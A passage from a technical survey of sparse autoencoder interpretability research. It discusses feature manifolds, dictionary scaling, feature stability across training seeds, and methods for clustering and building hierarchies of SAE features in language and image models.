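Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by varying one quantity, such as the temperature or a person's age, in an otherwise fixed sentence. Days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-shaped surface. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each formed a line, often curved. Moving activations along some of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, for example in the words it used to describe the temperature.

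They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis included only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. In the ideal case, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of features represents the whole manifold. The group needs only about as many features as there are dimensions in the flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a circle and three for a helix.

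No type of SAE reached this ideal on average. When the researchers added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, the variance explained kept rising well beyond that number before it levelled off. They distinguish two ways of using too many features. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the curve, and neighbours rarely fire together. In dilution, several redundant features fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. The Llama dictionaries mostly showed dilution, in which the whole group often has about ten times as many features as there are dimensions.

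Individual features responded to limited, overlapping ranges, much like brain cells that each respond to one part of a room. Years were more complicated because most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired on years ten apart, and others for the decade. For example, 1987 would activate a "7" feature, shared with 1977, and a "1980s" feature, shared with 1986. A simple chain of neighbouring years would miss the link between 1977 and 1987, so the group has to be arranged more like a grid.

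Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only a group of features together captures a manifold's geometry. When they projected the activations for days and colours onto the space spanned by just three features per manifold, the continuous shape was visible. A single feature gives only a position on one axis or a response to one patch of the manifold. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors did not recover the groups for days, colours and temperature, but measures of which features fire together did better (a later section compares clustering methods).

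Allowing more active features may make the redundancy worse. In a test on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each vector, the dictionary captured the manifolds best with about four active features. With many more, redundant features fired at each point. This conflicts with the advice from work on composites and absorption, where allowing too few active features caused the problems. A single number of active features for the whole dictionary may not suit both kinds of concept.

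### When features pile up on common manifolds

A dictionary has a limited number of features, so the ones it spends on years are not available for rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this as a problem of allocation. It assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the space. If concept $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ features, the dictionary minimises

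$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L(n)$ is the loss that remains on a concept when $n$ features represent it. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the first feature removes all the avoidable loss and a second is useless. A larger dictionary then adds concepts one by one, from the most common to the rarest.

On a manifold, a second or a hundredth feature may still help a little. The paper assumes that both quantities follow power laws, with concepts ranked by how common they are:

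$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means that rare concepts are very rare, so finding another one reduces the loss only slightly. A small $\beta$ means that extra features on the same manifold keep helping for a long time. In the best allocation, one more feature reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

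If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and features concentrate on the common manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many concepts. In this example, about a third of all features go to the most common manifold.

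The loss still falls as a smooth power law in both cases, so a good scaling curve does not rule out a pile-up. A single manifold can cause one. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

Whether this happens in practice depends heavily on the shape of the manifold. The researchers trained SAEs on points from circles and higher-dimensional spheres, all at distance 1 from the centre. The loss levelled off only after dozens of features for a circle, and after at least 10,000 for some of the higher-dimensional spheres. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs learned a set of axes instead of tiling the manifold, and the loss levelled off at roughly two features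 per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

The paper does not explain this change, but the encoder's fixed threshold is a likely reason. Suppose a feature fires within 30 degrees of its direction when the distance is 1. With the same threshold, it fires within about 64 degrees at distance 2 and never fires at distance 0.5, so it cannot cover the same narrow patch at every distance. TopK has no such threshold. It compares features with each other, so the feature with the nearest direction fires at any distance. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so the reassuring result may not carry over to TopK dictionaries.

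Varying strength seems realistic, since Engels and colleagues found it in GPT-2's circles. The researchers regard it as the best argument against a pile-up, but leave open which case applies to real models. Their estimates of $\alpha$ are rough. One, from the scaling laws of language models, ranges from 0.07 to 0.34. The other uses how often features fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, where frequency falls as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. The researchers treat these exponents as values of $\alpha$, but in their own formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, outside the range their model allows.

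Other evidence suggests that dictionaries do not place extreme numbers of features on simple curves. Thousands of features on one circle would be almost parallel to their neighbours, yet in some Gemma Scope dictionaries only 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Higher-dimensional manifolds could hold many more features without such close neighbours. The dilution in Llama shows that dictionaries use more features than they need to represent manifolds, but groups of that size are still tiny compared with a dictionary of 32,768 features.

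### A continuous ring or seven separate states

All of this assumes that the model uses the whole curve, but the evidence now suggests that it doesn't for days of the week. Engels and colleagues noticed that nothing lay between neighbouring days in their plots, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and found that the activations moved slightly toward Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the gaps more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

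In one experiment, researchers drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it at constant speed. At layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement had a smoother effect, which may explain why earlier work found gradual changes. The scores for the day names account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

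The researchers also looked for something that might occupy the gaps:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. |
| Uncertainty between two days | Activations moved toward the centre along the line for one day, not around the circle. |
| Ordinary web text | After removing the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, activations formed seven clusters. |

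Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far around the circle as the clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large movement outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

Days are the easiest case for this argument, because language has only seven names for them. Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour. The gaps between names are not always empty either. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January, although these are also separate words, not a continuous range.

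For weekdays, a dictionary with one feature per day matches a division that seems to exist in the model. The calendar order and the shared plane are also in the model, which is a good reason to group the seven features but not to merge them. Extra features for the same day are more likely to be artifacts. Bhalla and colleagues found that different types of SAE divided the space around the days differently, in ways that matched the design of each encoder.

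The smooth changes in the model's output suggest that it represents temperature continuously. If so, the curve and its order are real, but the boundaries between features are not. The number of features also depends on the dictionary's design. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of several dimensions instead of a single direction. On the image model DINOv3, a single block recovered a whole manifold of cabbages and cauliflowers.

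With an ordinary dictionary, the closest equivalent is to keep the features separate and add up what the group $G$ contributes on each token:

$$\hat{x}_G = \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The sum of the features gives a position on the curve, whichever features cover that stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found signs that this position is consistent across dictionaries, since their SAEs were much more similar in how they represented a given manifold than in their individual decoder vectors.

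## Two training runs on the same data

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Researchers can train two SAEs of the same size on the same activations, in the same order, and change only the seed. Any difference between the finished dictionaries is then an artifact of the starting weights, not a property of the model. A feature that appears in only one run may still match something real in the model.

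Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because two runs with the same objective can have the same artifacts, such as absorption. Runs can also agree because they started with the same decoder vectors. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder vector as a weighted average of typical data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs that had made these SAEs seem unusually stable all began with identical decoder vectors. When they gave each run its own random start, archetypal SAEs differed more between runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did.

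### How many features two runs share

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features first. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other dictionary so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

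Two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for more features, but slowly. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in an average run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with about 86% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and fired on fragments of longer words. So a single run can miss concepts that another run finds.

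Small dictionaries are much more reproducible than large ones. In the embedding dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, the share of features with a match in a second run was 91.8% at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096, and 54.5% at 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features.

Short training adds to the disagreement between runs, and you can't detect this from reconstruction error. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% after 50 million tokens.

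Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK dictionaries did. They suggest that TopK makes training more sensitive to the starting weights because a feature's activation jumps to zero when it drops out of the top $k$. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven dictionary types, with an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features. Part of the conflict may come from features that rarely or never fire, which match poorly. Song and colleagues averaged over every feature, and their L1 dictionary had more of these features.

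### Estimating the stability of a single feature

Two runs can show that a feature failed to recur once, but not how often it would recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For feature $i$ in one run, they estimated the probability of reappearance as

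$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ contains a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $d_i$, and 0 otherwise. A feature that recurs in 57 of the other 95 runs has a score of 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its score is at least 0.95 (at least 91 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most four runs). About half of the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable.

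They repeated the measurement on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features. The stable share ranged from 32% to 68% and the unstable share from 0.5% to 47%. As dictionary size increased, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia.

The type of dictionary also mattered, as these results for layer 7 of GPT-2 show:

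| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

These numbers support Paulo and Belrose on L1, although the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance. Earlier sections recommended allowing more active features to reduce composites and absorption, but the numbers also show that this makes features less stable across runs. The drop can be large. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and counted a feature as stable if it recurred in both of two other runs. With 64 active features, 64% of the dictionary's features were stable. With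 256, 3.4% were stable, or about 16% of those that fired often enough to measure.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Very few of those features were stable, yet a language model could still write descriptions of many of them that accurately predicted where they fired. So a good description is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

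### What stable and unstable features respond to

Stable features contributed most to reconstruction and next-word prediction in the main GPT-2 dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage. The damage was averaged over all tokens, so a rare feature could matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

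Unstable features mostly responded to spelling. Typical descriptions were "Tor" at the start of a word, or names starting with "Mc". Stable features more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" and "so as to", or to groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

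### Two sets of directions in one plane

A feature from one run may be missing from another run that represents the same information. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and its activations are spread evenly around the unit circle. One run learns three features with decoder vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each vector is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, so no pair has a cosine above 0.5, and a matching threshold of 0.7 would count no features as shared.

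Both sets can still rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features:

| Point on the circle | Activations in run 1 | Activations in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 at 0° | 1 at 60°, 1 at 300° |
| 30° | 1.15 at 0°, 0.58 at 120° | 1.15 at 60°, 0.58 at 300° |
| 60° | 1 at 0°, 1 at 120° | 1 at 60° |

Run 1 is sparser at 0 degrees and run 2 is sparser at 60 degrees. These differences cancel over the whole circle, so neither set has a lower training loss.

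To detect the agreement, one has to compare subspaces instead of single vectors. A subspace is the set of all points that a group of directions can reach, such as this plane. If $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace of one run, the share of a decoder vector $d$ from the other run that lies inside it is

$$\frac{\lVert P d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Here the share is 1 for all three features in run 2, although the best single match accounts for only 0.25 (0.5 squared).

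### Subspaces that recur without their features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether training produces this pattern by building artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost every time. The features they learned in the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. Even so, the subspaces the SAEs learned for this group were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

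The 20 features in the plane were real, because the researchers had put them there. They could recover some of these features by analysing what the SAE's reconstruction left out. So when features fail to recur, the model may still have preferred directions within the plane.

In GPT-2, the unstable features of each run also occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features closely approximated the subspace of another run's unstable features. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one run's decoder vectors worked almost as well on other runs.

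This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the artificial data. A subspace of 475 dimensions contains about 62% of the squared length of a random vector in 768 dimensions, so even random vectors would fit it fairly well. The measurement also pools all unstable features, so it does not show whether small groups of them each share a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some of the instability.

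One such mechanism is a dictionary with too many features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data made from 80 true features. The true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their matches in the dictionary, but features from different runs averaged only 0.77 with each other. Several learned features could represent the same true feature about equally well, and each run learned a different selection.

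Circuit comparisons also show features recombining between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tried to rebuild the attribution graph of one Pythia-70M run from the features of another. Using one counterpart for each original feature gave a score of 0.22, where 1 is a perfect copy. Using a combination of a few features for each one gave 0.57, and random combinations of the same size always did worse. Only 20% of the decoder vectors needed just one counterpart.

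### Grouping features whose members change

In the plane example, the group is reproducible although none of its members are. This supports grouping the three features in each run and treating the plane as the shared object, rather than giving each feature its own concept. The boundaries between the features depend on the seed, as they also do for features on a continuous concept manifold. Grouping by decoder similarity would miss this group, because its members have a cosine of −0.5 with one another.

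A group may also need features that are inactive on the prompt. At 0 degrees, run 1 uses one feature and run 2 uses two. Li found a similar problem in attribution graphs. The rebuilt graph scored 0.85 on the features active in the original run when it was built from all of the other run's features, but 0.47 when it was built from only that run's active features. Most of the drop came from features that had narrowly missed the top $k$.

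This interpretation would be wrong if unstable features in one run fell outside the matching subspace of another about as often as random vectors do. It would also lose support if most unstable features became stable with longer training, but the plateau at 8% suggests that some would remain unstable.

Lim and colleagues expected features with many close neighbours to be unstable, because directions in a crowded region could vary more between runs. But crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less, so the matches were specific features rather than arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. The higher recurrence of crowded features is a reason to doubt that small, densely covered planes cause most of the instability, because unstable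 features would then usually be crowded. It is weaker evidence about sparse groups, like the three features in the example, or about subspaces with hundreds of dimensions.

An experiment on image models seems to count against the group reading more directly. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from one run and its partner from another, then compared the changes in the model's output. The squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the original change for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. For poorly matched features, Li tried a weighted sum of all the features in the other run, which succeeded for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs in any setting.

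But the same test would fail in the plane example. The 60-degree feature in run 2 fires at both 0 and 60 degrees, and no fixed weighting of the features in run 1 gives the right contribution at both points. Even the best weights leave an error of about 64% around the circle. Yet removing all three features would have exactly the same effect in both runs, because it removes the whole plane. A fairer test would choose a small group of features in each run, remove each group in full and compare the effects on new text. If the effects differed substantially, the groups would not be equivalent, even if their decoder vectors spanned the same subspace.

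## Clustering a whole dictionary

To compare groups of features between two runs, researchers first have to find the groups. A dictionary of 32,768 features contains more than 500 million pairs, too many to read, so researchers use algorithms that group features across the whole dictionary without reference to any one prompt. Some compare the directions of the decoder vectors, and some use which features fire together. Others keep only the links between features that remain after accounting for all the other features.

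### Crowded regions of decoder vectors

HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions. For each decoder vector $a$, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance $c_k(a)$. It then measures the distance between two vectors as

$$d_k(a,b) = \max\{c_k(a),\; c_k(b),\; d(a,b)\}$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the ordinary distance. A vector in an empty region is therefore far from everything, even its closest neighbour. The algorithm joins vectors in order of increasing distance, keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of distances, and labels everything else as noise.

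UMAP draws a two-dimensional map of the vectors by connecting each one to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then placing connected points close together. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between vectors in hundreds of dimensions, so the map can split a group or place unrelated groups together. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* clusters the decoder vectors by cosine similarity and then uses UMAP to plot the result, so the distortion affects only the plots. Running UMAP before clustering would distort the clusters too.

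HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the best layer of GPT-2 Small, it placed about 35% of features in clusters. A feature labelled as noise can still be meaningful. It may have no closely related features, or they may be too spread out for the algorithm's settings, and the output doesn't distinguish these cases.

The clusters that did form were often easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 contained 17 features for compass directions, including four for "north" and its variants. Another had eight features for days of the week and "yesterday". A group of 11 seemed to be about cooking, although the automatic descriptions of three members mentioned only punctuation or numbers. The team takes this as a sign that describing whole groups works better than describing single features. That may be right, but someone who knows that the neighbours concern cooking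 will easily see cooking in the other three. A stricter test would be to mix an unrelated feature into the group and ask a reader to find it.

These clusters have been validated only by human judgment of selected examples. Engels and colleagues went further with their circles of days and months by moving activations within the plane of a cluster, which changed the model's answers. The compass cluster is good evidence that its members are related, but not that they should be merged, because it contains opposites as well as possible near-duplicates (the "north" features).

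Clustering by direction should work when a manifold is spread over many nearly parallel features. In a test on artificial data in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ordinary dictionaries of 256 features spread each circle, sphere or helix over tens to hundreds of such features, and HDBSCAN should find them. But Bhalla and colleagues point out that a small group of features that together span a manifold may be nearly perpendicular to each other. Clustering by direction would not find that group.

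### Features that fire together

Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They used spectral clustering, which divides a network of features into a chosen number of groups by cutting its weakest links. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

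They also clustered the features by cosine similarity and compared the two sets of groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels, so it is not due to chance. It could still be weak, because with 16,000 features even a weak relation would be far outside the range of chance. The groups are topics with thousands of members, much broader than a concept such as "Texas".

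Li and colleagues tried five measures of how features fire together, and the phi coefficient matched the geometry best. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two features, with each treated as on or off. An invented example with the compass features shows that the choice of measure and the size of the text block both matter. Suppose a text has 1,024,000 tokens in 4,000 blocks. Features for "north", "south", "coast" and "novel" each fire on 1,000 tokens, spread over 400 blocks, and no two fire on the same token.

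| Pair | Counted by | Shared | Jaccard | Phi | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "North" and "south" | Token | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.998 |
| "North" and "south" | Block | 200 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| "North" and "coast" | Block | 200 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| "North" and "novel" | Block | 40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.82 |

Simple matching, another of the five measures, is the share of tokens or blocks on which two features are both on or both off. It is high for every pair because rare features are usually both off.

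Clustering by direction puts "north" and "south" together, as it did in GPT-2, and would probably leave out "coast". Counting co-activations by token keeps "north" and "south" apart, since it would join only features that fire on the same word, such as duplicates for "north". Counting them by block joins "north", "south" and "coast", because all three occur in the same kind of text. The block-level group is useful for finding passages about geography but is a poor candidate for a single concept.

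Smaller groups require a cutoff, and the result can depend heavily on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studies a driving model's features on 106,360 road scenes. The researchers dropped features that fired on fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, which left 258 of 384. They linked pairs whose phi coefficient passed a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster, so a chain of moderate correlations could join unrelated features. At a threshold of 0.20, a single cluster contained 238 of the 258 features.

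Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* describes clusters of features in GPT-2 Small that fire together and map out interpretable subspaces. The clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew, which suggests that they are partly an artifact of small dictionaries. However, a larger dictionary may cover the same subspaces with narrower features that fire one at a time, in which case the features would still cluster by geometry but no longer by co-activation.

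The encoder can have the same effect. A matching-pursuit SAE, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks features one at a time, matching each to the part of the activation that is still unexplained. After one of two similar features has fired, little remains for the other to explain, so the dictionary can contain closely aligned features that rarely fire together.

### Removing indirect links

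Two features may fire together only because a third is related to both. Suppose a "weather report" feature has a correlation of 0.7 with both a "north" feature and a "rain" feature, which have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Since 0.49 is 0.7 times 0.7, the "weather report" feature accounts for all of the correlation between "north" and "rain". A graph of conditional dependence would link each of them to "weather report" but not to each other.

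Nodewise LASSO is one way to build such a graph. It predicts each feature's activation from the activations of the others, with a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_{\beta_i}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(f_i(x_t) - \sum_{j\ne i}\beta_{ij} f_j(x_t)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j\ne i}|\beta_{ij}|$$

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. The graph links two features only if each has a non-zero weight in predicting the other.

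An early trial used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B. To save computation, it limited each feature's candidate neighbours to the features most correlated with it. The trial repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of text. Each sample also had a null version, in which every feature's activations were shuffled separately so that no real relation between features remained.

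| Samples in which a link appears | Links found | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Almost all the links that appeared in at least one sample are therefore probably false, but only about 3% of those that appeared in two or more are likely to be. The 302 most stable links connected only 227 features. Some of these features formed small grammatical groups, such as nine for possessive pronouns and five for negations. The largest connected set had 98 features, and its subgroups were less coherent. Link strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity.

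Many of the smallest groups looked like duplicates with similar decoder vectors, which is what LASSO should produce. If A and A′ are near-copies and B is related to both, A′ predicts A almost perfectly and B adds nothing. The same holds when predicting A′, so LASSO drops B's links to both and leaves A and A′ as an isolated pair. The method is therefore good at finding duplicates but can separate them from the larger group of related features.

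Resampling rules out the possibility that a link is due to the particular text drawn, but not that it is an artifact of the dictionary. Every sample used the same dictionary, so an artifact such as absorption would recur just as reliably as a link that reflects the model. The trial did not include retraining the dictionary with another seed, which would be a stricter test.

Bhalla and colleagues used a related method, the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. It treats each feature as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and gives each combination the probability

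$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. A positive coupling means that they tend to fire together. A strongly negative one means that one tends to fire when the other doesn't, as with features that cover separate patches of a curve, so it also counts toward grouping them.

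In a very small test, the researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature fires given that another does separated the three families best, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed. In a full dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

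Negative couplings are hard to establish for rare features. In the compass example, "north" and "south" would share about one token by chance alone, so finding none is very weak evidence that they exclude each other. Finding none in ten times as much text would be convincing. For two features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens, an equally convincing test would need about 100 billion tokens.

### Broad and narrow features

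None of these clusters records which feature is broader. Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from image features by linking a parent $p$ to a child $c$ when at least 90% of the child's total activation falls on images where the parent also fires:

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\; p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\; c \text{ fires}} a_c(x)} \ge 0.9$$

The rule misses complete absorption. It would not link "starts with S" to "short", because the S feature does not fire on that word.

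They then scored the hierarchies without human labels:

| What a good hierarchy should have | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Coherent features | Average similarity of the images on which a feature fires |
| Children more specific than parents | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Similar siblings | Similarity of the images that most activate each child |
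| Parents active with their children | Share of the child's images on which the parent fires |
| Parents at least as strong as children | Share of images where this holds when both fire |
| Parents often refined | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child fires |
| Matching strengths | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

They used ImageNet, an image collection with a known hierarchy of categories, to check the measures that don't depend on activation strength. Child categories scored as more specific than their parents on 94% of the hierarchy's links, so the specificity measure seems sound.

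The main tests used SAEs with about 6,100 features on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. With an ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP, about a third of the features entered the hierarchy. Most children were more specific than their parents, but the strengths of parents and children often didn't match. A Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes gave a deeper hierarchy with 3,341 features.

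In this SAE, mentioned earlier, about 1,700 features on CLIP and 700 on DINOv2 had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. These are roughly half and a third of the features in the respective hierarchies, so near-duplicates may account for part of the hierarchies' size. The average Jaccard index between siblings on CLIP was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary SAE.

The matching-pursuit SAE produced an empty hierarchy on CLIP because its similar features rarely fire together. Every comparison used the same CLIP model, so a missing hierarchy can be an artifact of the SAE's encoder. The other hierarchies barely changed in size across three seeds, but each seed may have linked different features.

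Human judgment can also mislead. One hierarchy put swimming pools and billiard tables under a shared "pool" feature. The group makes little visual sense, but Grandien and colleagues attribute it to the captions CLIP learned from. If they are right, a person who rejected the group would overlook something real about the model.

### Features with several parents

A tree allows each feature only one parent, but a "blue square" feature belongs under both "blue" and "square". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests complete sets of parents instead of one link at a time. All the parents in a set must usually fire when the child does, and together they must match the child's contribution to the reconstruction better than smaller or alternative sets do. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes redundant copies.

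In a dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7707 fires on references to appellants in litigation. Its three parents cover appellate phrases, forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and terms for parties to a lawsuit.

| Set of features | Match to the child's contribution (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Best single parent | 0.25 |
| Best two of the three parents | 0.45 |
| Best alternative set of three | 0.46 |
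| All three parents | 0.55 |

The child fired on 484 tokens, and all three parents fired on 442 of them. The three parents fired together on only six other tokens. Feature 7707 therefore fires almost exactly when all three parents do, so it could be a composite of the kind Till described. Adding it to its parents reduces the error by only 6% of the error with no features. Its placement under all three parents is well supported, but it is less clear whether the model has a separate concept for it.

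Of the roughly 30,700 features, 65% had no links, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. The rest were parents with no parent of their own. The large number of unlinked features suggests that many features in HDBSCAN's noise category may really be isolated.

Shen and colleagues checked a sample of links on new text. They tested whether the relation still held and whether the child still added information. They also had a language model judge whether each link made sense, without telling it which method had produced the link. About 70% of the links passed all three tests, compared with 41% of links found afterwards in an ordinary SAE.

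The method uses the graph to train the dictionary, so these links are not independent evidence about the model. A term in the loss favors features that fit the relations already found, and the method then searches for relations again. The number of features with parents rose from 3,125 to 7,091 after this training. Testing on new text can confirm that the final features are related, but not that the model had those relations before the dictionary was trained to show them.

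The researchers also ablated the leading feature for a first letter. The average effect, measured in the model's raw output scores, was 3.91, up from 3.23 with an ordinary SAE. Single features had become more effective, as expected with less absorption, but this experiment does not test any parent–child link. To test the links for feature 7707, one could remove the three parents' contributions and check whether later layers still respond to appellants.

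### Knowledge graphs for one subject

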